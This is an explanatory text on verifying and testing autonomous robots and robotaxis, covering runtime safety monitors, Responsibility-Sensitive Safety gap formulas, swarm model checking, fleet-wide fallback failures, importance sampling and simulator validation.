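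Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and a safe fallback controller on one chip but under separate operating systems, so that a delay in the network's software can't delay the fallback controller. They tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback controller prevented faults caused by the network.

The monitor needs a description of the states from which the safe controller can still recover. In the example, these are combinations of speed and distance. For more complicated machines, engineers often calculate a region of states that lies inside the true one, which is cautious but makes the monitor intervene when it doesn't have to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to avoid some of these interventions by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculating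 the region for its current circumstances. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

Every device in a fleet carries the same monitor, so a monitor that mistakes low sun for an obstacle could stop every robot on a west-facing pavement at the same hour. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, warns that the complexity of monitoring grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. This is a fair warning for anyone who wants to check every combination of what the devices might do together, but it is too pessimistic for monitors that each look after one device, because twice as many devices need only twice as many monitors.

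### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules, developed by Mobileye engineers, that a driverless car can check while it drives. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They don't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

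The basic rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case that the rule allows for, the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes only gently. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

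For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. These values are illustrative, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

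When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must remain stopped.

The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe, and at that moment the car begins its proper response. By the definition of d, the car then either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. If it stops, it starts again only when the gap is safe. Either way, the car continues with a safe gap, so the same reasoning covers the rest of the trip.

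A car can apply the rule separately to each vehicle around it and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. If they did, a car might have to brake for one vehicle and accelerate for another.

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car may hit it at about 23 km/h. If the front car crashes into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the rear car could hit the front car at up to about 51 km/h. The proof also assumes that the front car doesn't roll backwards, and that the rear car's brakes and response time are as good as stated.

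Engineers could protect against a front car that brakes harder by raising b_max, but the gaps would grow. In the extreme case, the car assumes that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the gap in the example becomes 65.4 metres. If every car were 5 metres long and kept this distance, a lane would carry about 1,020 cars an hour, compared with 1,590 at the shorter distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard such driving as too defensive for normal traffic. The choice of b_max matters more in a fleet because thousands of cars will use the same value.

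The formula also depends on an accurate distance measurement. Calculating the gap correctly would not have helped the robotaxi that tracked only the front half of an articulated bus. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and want at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object.

Other traffic situations need their own rules and proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal verification of RSS, has one theorem for cars moving in the same direction and another for cars driving towards each other, where both must brake. It treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop and change gear to go from one to the other.

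### Model checking a swarm

RSS works on pairs of cars. Swarms are harder to verify because their designers care about the behaviour of the whole group. Dixon, Winfield and Fisher (2011) used *model checking* for this in *Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. A model-checking program searches every possible behaviour of a mathematical model for one that breaks a stated requirement, whereas a simulation covers only the runs someone chooses to try.

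They applied it to the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a swarm together, which *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, extended version, 2012) describes in detail. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks by radio which neighbours are in range. If fewer than α of them answer, the robot turns round, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't bunch together.

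Real robots can stand anywhere and face any direction, which would give infinitely many possibilities. The researchers therefore modelled them on a square grid with at most one robot in each square. A robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time, and can detect others in the eight squares around it. If it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the opposite side.

A *state* of this model lists each robot's square, direction and current mode. A *transition* is a permitted step from one state to the next, such as one robot moving a square north. A robot that loses contact must eventually regain it. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this requirement is written □♦con_i, meaning that at every moment (□) there must be a later moment (♦) at which robot i is connected. If the requirement fails, the program returns a counterexample, which is a sequence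 of steps that violates it.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) report in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* that the requirement was false in earlier models of the alpha algorithm. In one counterexample, three robots on a 5 × 5 grid all end up driving south for ever at the same speed, and one of them never reconnects.

Someone then has to decide whether the algorithm is wrong or the model too crude. Real robots would probably not stay exactly parallel for ever, because their wheels slip and their speeds differ, but a designer might still want a rule that deals with long parallel runs. Dixon and colleagues decide by hand, changing either the algorithm or the model and checking again until the program finds no more errors and the model is realistic enough to be convincing.

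The number of states limits how large a swarm model checking can verify. On an 8 × 8 grid, a robot with four possible directions and two modes has 64 × 4 × 2 = 512 possible states. Three robots have 512³ combinations, and recording whose turn it is to move triples this to 403 million. N robots have N × 512^N states, so four have 275 billion and ten have about 10^28, although only some of these can be reached from the starting positions. In 2013, the best model-checking programs could handle about 10^15 states or somewhat more, far fewer than the total for ten robots.

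Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states to check by describing every position relative to one robot. If the whole swarm shifts two squares east, the relative positions stay the same, so the program has to check only one state instead of many. For three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, this cut the checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The saving is roughly a factor of 100 to 250 on the larger grid, but adding one robot multiplies the number of states by more than 500.

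### Proofs for any number of robots

An operator may not know in advance how many robots will be working on a given day, so a successful check of three robots is not enough. Dixon asks how anyone can be sure that a property proved for n robots still holds for n + 1. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for a *cutoff*, a small number of robots whose behaviour shows whether the property holds for every larger number.

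In their example, each robot moves forward along its own track, one position at a time, and must stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor may be wrong by one position in either direction. The robot stops as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. At position 1 the sensor can read at most 2, so the robot can't stop too early. At position 4 it reads at least 3, so the robot can't overshoot.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also wanted to show that when any robot halts, it can infer that all the others are between positions 2 and 4. This property involves only two robots at a time. Since the robots are identical, and additional robots can't make the two behave in any new way, checking two is enough. The check took less than a tenth of a second. When Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to check 90 robots directly, the program had not finished building the model after an hour.

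This shortcut works only for a restricted class of systems. The general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) relaxes some of the restrictions and applies a new method to the alpha algorithm. The method follows one robot in detail. For the others, it records which states are occupied but not how many robots are in each, so the record stays finite however large the swarm is.

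A property that holds in this simplified model holds in a swarm of any size, but a failure in the model is inconclusive because the model allows behaviour that can't arise in any real swarm. When a robot leaves a state, for example, the list doesn't show whether another robot is still there, so the program has to consider both possibilities. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, later gave a procedure for a formally defined class of swarms that can establish either that a property holds or that it fails. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, notes that the problem becomes undecidable again when the robots act partly at random, and its own method can't answer every case.

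Faulty robots are another difficulty. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faults to a model of the alpha algorithm to find out what proportion of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate. It also mentions a finding that a partly failed robot causes more trouble than one that has failed completely. In the alpha algorithm, this might happen because a robot with broken wheels and a working radio keeps answering its neighbours, so they may stay near it instead of moving on.

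### The model and the world

A proof of this kind gives certainty only about the model. In the 2013 example, each robot has its own track, so a halted robot can't block another. The result for any number of robots would not carry over to robots that share a track. Even if every robot followed its rule, the first robot halting at position 2 would force those behind it to stop at positions 0 and 1, where the specification forbids halting.

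Two reasonable models of the same algorithm can also give different answers. Antuña and colleagues built their own model of the alpha algorithm, with an explicit rule for avoiding collisions. Its results differed from those of the earlier model for the same numbers of robots and grid sizes.

Errors in a formal model often appear only in testing. Dixon describes a robot that hands a table leg to a person once its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg and holding it. The researchers had checked a formal model of the handover, but in simulation the robot sometimes dropped the leg because its gripper failed, and the model didn't include gripper failure. Then ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the real robot. Its sensors sometimes wrongly registered too little pressure or a badly placed hand, a fault that neither the model nor the simulator had included.

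### When a hundred devices stop at once

For a single damaged car, a safe stop is usually worthwhile even if it blocks a lane. Suppose a city has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour to remove a car. One stopped car blocks its lane for half an hour. If 100 cars stop at once, the last ten are not cleared for five hours, and the cars block lanes for a total of 275 hours. A hundred times as many cars cause 550 times as much obstruction, even if traffic never delays the crews.

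Drones face a similar problem because they can't stop in the air for long. According to TII, a technical fault during a 500-drone light show in Melbourne in July 2023 led as many as 440 drones to attempt emergency landings in the Yarra River, where almost 350 were lost. Nobody was hurt. Landing at once is a sensible fallback over an empty field, but these drones were over water, so the designers' rule was wrong for nearly the whole fleet.

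Runtime monitors rarely prevent this. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors focus on the safety of a single vehicle, for example by checking that it avoids collisions and stays on the road. A hundred cars could each pass these checks and still block a ring road together.

The best fallback depends on how many devices are likely to need it at once. A car whose laser scanner breaks may have to stop in its lane because it can no longer see well enough to pull over, but broken scanners usually affect one car at a time. A lost network link can affect every car in the city, but their sensors still work, so they could drive to the kerb and park. Pulling over takes more software than stopping, and the designers have to verify that software. A car that moves without supervision can also still hit someone on the way.

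Designers can also spread the responses out. If each solar inverter disconnects at a slightly different frequency, or reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises, the grid doesn't lose all their power at once. For cars, an operator could set different waiting times before a safe stop, but only for faults where the cars can still drive safely until they stop.

### Do more safeguards help?

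The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow thought a system with both properties would eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine, however carefully people ran it.

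Each new safeguard adds a part that can fail or interact with the others. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people run hazardous technology with few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* seemed to do better than Perrow's theory would suggest. They train constantly, have people check one another's work, and encourage staff to report small mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can make decisions regardless of rank.

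The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more support for Perrow's. Nancy Leveson and colleagues later criticised both sides for confusing reliability with safety and for leaving their main concepts vague. They thought Perrow was too pessimistic and the Berkeley researchers were too optimistic.

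Robotaxi operators can copy much of what the Berkeley researchers admired, such as reporting small faults before they combine. But an aircraft carrier's crew can often see trouble developing, whereas a network failure may stop a hundred cars before anyone in the control room understands it. Perrow's argument is strongest for safeguards that many vehicles share. A safe stop triggered by network failure makes every car in the city depend on that network, while a monitor that brakes one delivery robot based on its own sensors adds few interactions between robots.

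## Simulated tests: searching for rare failures

Nobody can write a formal model of everything a robotaxi's neural networks might do on a busy street, so developers test the complete driving software in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody and a computer can simulate the same street thousands of times. Good driving software causes crashes so rarely that nearly all of these runs end without one. Researchers have developed ways to find the few runs that fail and to estimate how often such failures would happen in real traffic.

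### One test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to test how a robotaxi merges from a side road onto a main road while a van approaches. Engineers call this situation a *scenario*. *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment* explains how PEGASUS, a German research project, refines a scenario in four stages. The project starts with a general description (a car merges in front of a van), sets ranges (the van is 20 to 100 metres from the junction), and picks values (35 metres). It then fixes everything else, including the behaviour of every other object, to produce a test case that a computer can run.

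The simulated van may follow a script, such as holding 50 km/h whatever happens, or obey simple rules, such as braking when a car pulls out close ahead. The developer can also let a copy of the robotaxi's own software drive it.

Next, the simulator has to supply what the robotaxi's sensors would detect. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020) describes OmniCAV, a British project that built a virtual copy of a 32-kilometre loop of roads in Oxfordshire. Physical sensors can't detect virtual objects, so the project modelled the sensors inside the simulator and connected the car's real software to them. Other simulators leave out the sensors and give the driving software a list of nearby objects, which testers can corrupt on purpose. For *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without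 traffic lights, about half of them with false perceptions. Missed vehicles, phantom objects and delays all raised the odds of a collision. One kind of position error brought the vehicles closer together without significantly raising those odds.

The driving software responds with commands to steer, accelerate or brake. The simulator moves every vehicle accordingly, advances its clock by a fraction of a second and calculates new sensor input. This loop repeats until the robotaxi completes the merge, crashes or runs out of time.

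Another program then decides whether the robotaxi passed. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) lists common measures, such as the number of collisions, lane departures, and the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. A program that counts only collisions would pass a robotaxi that never leaves the side road, so the developer also has to check that the car makes progress.

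A test can pass an unsafe car or fail a safe one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that merges at constant speed without reacting to an approaching van. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and can collide only within 5 metres of the merging point, the car passes whenever their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. The test is informative only if the car would crash at constant speed.

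Testers can also fail a car unfairly by making another vehicle swerve into it when it has no way to escape. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one testing tool in which the other simulated vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes. In another tool, where vehicles started at random positions and held a constant speed, the other vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 crashes. A developer who adjusted the car after each of these crashes could make it too timid for normal traffic.

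### Replaying, varying and generating scenarios

The most direct way to get scenarios is to replay recorded drives with new software in the car. The streets and drivers are realistic, but the recorded vehicles cannot respond to what the new software does. If the robotaxi brakes a second earlier than it did on the real trip, the recorded car behind it keeps going and may hit it. Testing solar inverters against a recording of the grid's frequency has the same defect, because the recorded frequency does not respond even if a thousand inverters disconnect.

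Developers can make a recorded event more demanding by varying it in simulation. They might keep the street and the vehicles but move a van from 60 metres away to 35, or add rain. This can reveal that the robotaxi only just avoided a crash on the original trip. Varying recorded events won't produce a hazard that no recorded drive included, such as a loose horse.

Generated scenarios can include rare hazards, such as a horse on the road. A program may build them from rules, at random, or by combining the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Random generation often misses unusual streets. For example, the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so few random routes cross one.

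Generated crashes also tend to repeat one another. Li and colleagues report that the tool DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of these were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect what the tested car should do. Counting each accident as a separate fault would therefore considerably overstate the number of faults.

### Why random simulation is slow

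Developers could estimate how often a car fails by generating scenarios at random, with each kind of situation as common as in real traffic, and counting the failures. As with deaths on real roads, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures they count. A relative error of 10%, meaning a standard deviation of a tenth of the average, requires about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

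Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, took 26 hours to simulate 2,000 runs of a truck on a highway, or about 47 seconds a run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at their cloud computing price of $1.20 an hour. A company could rent 1,000 machines and finish in eight weeks, but the results would cover only the scenarios the company had chosen to simulate.

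### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous cases more common in the tests than they are on the road, and then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests. The developer draws n cases, x₁ to xₙ, according to q and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

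where F is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it passes. A case that is 50 times as common in the tests as on the road therefore counts only one fiftieth as much.

In the merging test, suppose 1 van in 10,000 arrives dangerously close, and the robotaxi hits 1% of these vans and no others. Its true failure rate is one in a million merges. The developer runs 20,000 tests and puts the van dangerously close in half of them. These 10,000 tests produce about 100 crashes. A close van is 5,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is 100/5,000 divided by 20,000, which is one in a million. The relative error is 10%, as before, but the developer needed only 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

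The accuracy of the estimate depends on having the right p. If close vans are twice as common on the road as in the traffic data, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, however many tests the developer runs.

A more serious error occurs when the tests miss a kind of failure. Suppose the robotaxi also fails to detect white vans against a low sun and hits every one. Such a van appears in 1 merge in 100,000, at a comfortable distance, so the true failure rate is 11 in a million. The 10,000 tests with ordinary vans have only about a 10% chance of including one. In nine studies out of ten, the developer would still report a failure rate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the tenth, a single crash would raise the estimate to about 100 in a million.

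A developer who tested only cases with close vans, because all the known crashes involved them, would never find this fault, even with a billion runs. The formula is right on average only if q(x) is above zero for every case in which the car can fail. The developer could not tell from the results that a fault had been missed, because the error margin is calculated from the same runs that missed it.

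With this fault, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each merge 25 times a day would make 100,000 merges a day and hit a white van about once a day. The best protection is to draw some of the tests from ordinary traffic and add cases from sources unrelated to the known crashes, such as accident reports for human drivers.

### Teaching the other traffic to be dangerous

A developer who chooses q by hand has to know in advance what is dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, which in this case are given for crashes. But crashes are so rare in realistic traffic that the program gets almost no rewards to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) call this difficulty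 the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

The researchers solved this by removing uneventful driving from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan centre where some of them work, explains that the method drops the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. A ten-minute drive might have 6,000 steps, of which perhaps 20 affect whether anyone crashes. The program cuts the other 5,980 and joins the 20 together, so the reward for a crash is linked to the decisions that led to it.

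Feng and colleagues claimed that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, a developer would need only 1,000 to 100,000 runs instead of the 100 million. The estimate would settle sooner, but it could still be wrong if the test missed a kind of crash.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a later paper that uses similar ideas, shows how this could happen. Its method averages several estimates of the risk that a situation will lead to a crash, and keeps the situation only if the average is above zero. If all the estimates wrongly put the risk at zero, as they might for the white van against a low sun, the program deletes the situation and never learns from it.

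### Searching for the likeliest crash

Developers who want to find and fix failures, but don't need to know how often they occur, can use *adaptive stress testing*. A reinforcement learning program disturbs the test at every step, for example by shifting where a truck perceives another vehicle to be. It searches for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a crash.

At each step, the program receives a reward of log p(a), the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance a that it chose, so a likely disturbance gets a higher reward than an unlikely one. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, their probability densities multiply and the logarithms add up, so the total measures how likely the whole series is. A run without a crash ends with a fixed penalty, plus a further penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. A near miss therefore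 brings a smaller penalty than a wide one, which guides the program towards crashes before it has caused any.

In July 2026 Warner and colleagues reported the first use of this method on a commercial planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path. The planner belongs to Torc Robotics, an American developer of driverless trucks. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the errors along the road have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The researchers chose these errors as an upper bound, so a sensor that meets its specification should have errors no larger than these.

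Random errors caused no crash in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, starts with 500 random series of errors and keeps the 30% in which the vehicles came closest. It trains a generative model on those, draws new series from the model, and repeats the process. After the same number of training runs, it caused crashes in about 3% of 300 runs.

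The second method did better than these percentages suggest. Adaptive stress testing kept finding similar crashes, a weakness known as mode collapse, and its errors were much less likely than the second method's. The second method found more varied crashes, with errors about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. The balance between finding likely errors and causing many crashes depends partly on the penalties. In preliminary tests, a lower fixed penalty for runs without a crash led stress testing to choose more likely errors but cause fewer crashes.

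A developer also has to examine each crash before attributing it to the planner. In four of the nine crashes that the second method found, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The other five were failures of the planner.

Neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash on the road. The paper uses the idea of importance sampling to concentrate the search on failures, but doesn't reweight the results to estimate a real-world rate. The 2,000 random runs produced no crashes, which by the 3/n bound only limits the rate to at most about 1 crash in 670 cut-ins under the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues attribute the absence of crashes to the planner's high reliability, but showing this would take a much longer test.

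The study covers a single type of cut-in. Torc helped fund it, and three of its nine authors work there. The researchers extracted typical error patterns from 300 of the stress-test crashes, and these patterns caused crashes in every scenario the researchers tested. Despite its narrow scope, the study is useful to Torc because if the company corrects the planner's response to such a pattern, every truck that runs the software will receive the correction.

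### Failures in easy cases

If a car that passes a hard case always passed the easier ones, developers could skip most tests and look only for the hardest case a car can reasonably handle. Many testing methods rely on this assumption, and Li and colleagues examined whether it holds for eight openly available driving systems. Four, including Baidu's Apollo, have separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four are neural networks that turn sensor input directly into driving decisions.

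In each test, the car had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction. Another vehicle approached at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle stood beyond the point where their paths met. From the car's acceleration and braking, the researchers calculated the smallest distances at which it could still safely go first. They then moved the other vehicles farther away. This makes the test easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe, and the car gains new options.

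Five of the eight systems, including all four neural networks and one of the four modular systems, passed a hard case and then failed an easier one. These failures occurred in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests, depending on the system and the situation. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee consistent behaviour in a single large network.

Failures were far more common in tests near the borderline, where a car has to judge precisely whether to go or wait. One system failed 71.5% of these tests at junctions with yield signs. Hard cases are therefore still a good place to look for faults.

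The systems were also inconsistent in ways unrelated to difficulty. A neural network called LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second vehicle did not affect whether the original merge was safe.

Even braking depended on the speed at which the test began. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it reached that speed while already slowing down from 30. For seven of the eight systems, a tester who watched the car stop from 30 could not safely conclude that it would also stop from every lower starting speed within the distance it had left when it slowed to that speed.

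Li and colleagues conclude that testing can't provide strong guarantees unless developers design driving systems to behave consistently. They tested open systems in simulators, so their results don't show how often commercial robotaxis fail in easy cases. But the results do refute the general rule that a system that passes the hardest test will also pass easier ones.

Common failures are easy to find with random tests. If a system fails 4% of easy cases, about 75 tests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A fault that appears in 1 easy case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests for the same chance. Across a fleet, such a fault can cause more failures than hard cases do, because most driving is easy. If a robotaxi fleet makes 100,000 merges a day, the fault would cause about ten failures a day. If 1 merge in 10,000 is hard and the cars fail half of the hard ones, those would add only about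 five.

A developer can use hard cases to find faults, but needs a separate sample of easy ones to estimate the failure rate. Importance sampling can combine the two, as long as a fair share of the runs are easy cases.

### When robotaxis meet each other

Most simulated tests involve one robotaxi among scripted vehicles or simple imitations of human drivers. Moylan notes that human drivers vary in how they respond to the same conditions, whereas copies of one driving system tend to respond alike. Two robotaxis may therefore each predict that the other will give way, or both wait, and a test with only one robotaxi would not reveal either problem.

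*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle that crosses its path. When the researchers replace the scripted vehicle with a second automated car that has the same starting point and destination, the two cars react to each other and collide.

Their testing program, EVITA, looks for such encounters by imitating evolution. It starts with ten random scenarios, each with several cars running the same driving system, and gives every car a starting position, a speed and a destination. It then changes the scenarios at random, recombines them and keeps the better ones. A scenario scores well if the cars often change their planned paths because of each other, traffic lights or road signs, if these changes differ from those in earlier scenarios, and if few cars are involved, which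 makes it easier to work out what went wrong.

The researchers tested two driving systems on six road networks. FrenetiX, a research planner, drove on five highway and suburban networks with two to eight cars in each simulation. Apollo drove around a city block in Sunnyvale, California, with two to five cars. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and compared EVITA with DoppelTest. DoppelTest also puts several copies of a system on the road, but it searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules.

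With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. The researchers classified the collisions by the part of the car that was hit, the relative speed and the angle. EVITA also found more varied collisions on all five FrenetiX networks, although the total number was not significantly different on one of them. Most collisions in both experiments happened at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h.

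Searching for varied interactions therefore seems to reveal more kinds of crash than searching for crashes directly, at least on these roads. The variety of interactions doesn't fully explain the result with Apollo, where DoppelTest produced a similar number of interactions and slightly more variety, but fewer kinds of collision. EVITA also can't always determine whether a car changed its path because of another vehicle, though the researchers found few such mistakes when they checked a sample.

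These experiments don't show how often robotaxis would collide with each other in a city. EVITA deliberately creates awkward encounters and, unlike importance sampling, has no weights to convert its results into a real-world rate. In each experiment, all the automated cars run the same system, so the results also leave out encounters between robotaxis from different companies.

Groups of up to eight cars are also too small to reproduce the stoppage in Wuhan. To test for a similar failure, a developer would have to simulate hundreds of cars together with the mobile phone network, the company's servers and the recovery crews. The simulation could use simpler driving software, because its main purpose would be to measure how many cars stop and which streets they block.

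Early service is a poor substitute for tests of this kind. If robotaxis meet other vehicles at random and the rest of the traffic stays the same, doubling a small fleet makes encounters between robotaxis about four times as common, because there are twice as many robotaxis and each is about twice as likely to meet another. When a pilot fleet of 100 cars grows to 4,000, such encounters become about 1,600 times as common, so a type of collision that the pilot fleet would have once in four years could happen about once a day.

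## Checking the model against the world

A simulated test is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. If the virtual brakes are too strong, every virtual trip repeats the error, and the whole fleet may go into service relying on stronger brakes than it has. Engineers *validate* a simulator by running the same tests in it and in the real world and comparing the results. When this check is weak, a model can miss how real equipment behaves, as in North America, where solar plants have for a decade cut their output in ways that grid models did not predict.

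### The same test twice

To validate a simulator's braking, a developer might drive a robotaxi at 54 km/h towards a dummy pedestrian on a closed track. Instruments record when the car detects the dummy, when it starts to brake, how its speed falls and where it stops. The developer then recreates the test in the simulator, with the same speed, road surface and light, and compares each measurement with the simulated result. The European Union, whose Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of driverless vehicles, suggests similar measures, including detection rates, speeds over time and the moment when braking begins.

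The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever turns up. An error of half a metre hardly matters if the car stops 10 metres short of the dummy, but it matters a lot if the car has to park 30 centimetres from a kerb.

Real runs vary, so the developer has to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. In ten real runs, the car might stop between 2 and 5 metres from the dummy, with an average of 3.5 metres. A simulator in which it always stops at 3.5 metres has the right average but leaves out the runs in which the car comes closest to the dummy.

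Comparing only stopping distances can also hide two errors that cancel. Suppose the real car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the simulated car brakes at 7.1 but starts 0.2 seconds too late. From 54 km/h, both stop in about 19 metres. From 90 km/h, the real car needs 52 metres and the simulated one only 49. The developer can catch these errors by checking the models of the sensors, brakes and tyres separately before checking them together. Replacing simulated parts with real ones also helps. Engineers can connect the car's real computer to a simulated street, or run a real car on a test bed or track while its computer receives virtual traffic.

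Validation should end by stating how closely the model matches reality and under what conditions, for example that simulated and measured stopping distances agree to within half a metre on dry asphalt, in daylight, at 20 to 60 km/h. Outside those conditions, a simulated result is an unchecked prediction.

### From gentle braking to emergency stops

Developers can collect data on ordinary driving cheaply, but a simulator that matches those data may still model emergencies very badly. For example, a simulator might wrongly give tyres as much grip on a wet road as on a dry one. In normal traffic the robotaxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which wet tyres can easily manage, so the simulated and real cars both stop from 54 km/h in 37.5 metres, whether or not it is raining. Another thousand gentle stops would not reveal the error.

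Then a child runs into the road 15 metres ahead, in the rain. The simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops after 14 metres. The real car can brake at only 5, and it is still travelling at 31 km/h when it reaches the child. The gentle stops could not have revealed the error, because a comparison checks only the parts of a model that affect the result, and the limit of the tyres' grip had no effect on those stops.

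The number of comparisons also limits how much accuracy the tests can show. If the results match in all 300 paired tests, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of similar cases, by the 3/n bound. A developer who uses the simulator to estimate a failure rate of one in a million merges is assuming far more accuracy than those tests have shown.

Programs that search for rare crashes steer the simulated car towards conditions in which nobody has compared the simulator with reality, so some of the crashes they find may be impossible on a real road. The developer can check by recreating a sample of them on a track. To find real crashes that the simulator misses, the developer also has to repeat on the track some of the hard tests that the simulated car passed.

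### European conditions for simulated evidence

A manufacturer seeking EU approval can submit simulated tests as evidence if the simulator is credible. Annex III of the 2022 regulation, since amended, sets out a *credibility assessment*. The manufacturer has to document what the simulator is for, what its models assume, where their data came from and who is competent to use it. The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, so that anyone can trace a result to the version used.

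The manufacturer then checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and varies the inputs to see which ones affect the results most. In the braking example, this would reveal the importance of tyre grip if the manufacturer varied it during an emergency stop. Next, the manufacturer compares the results with real tests, using measures and thresholds that it has defined and justified.

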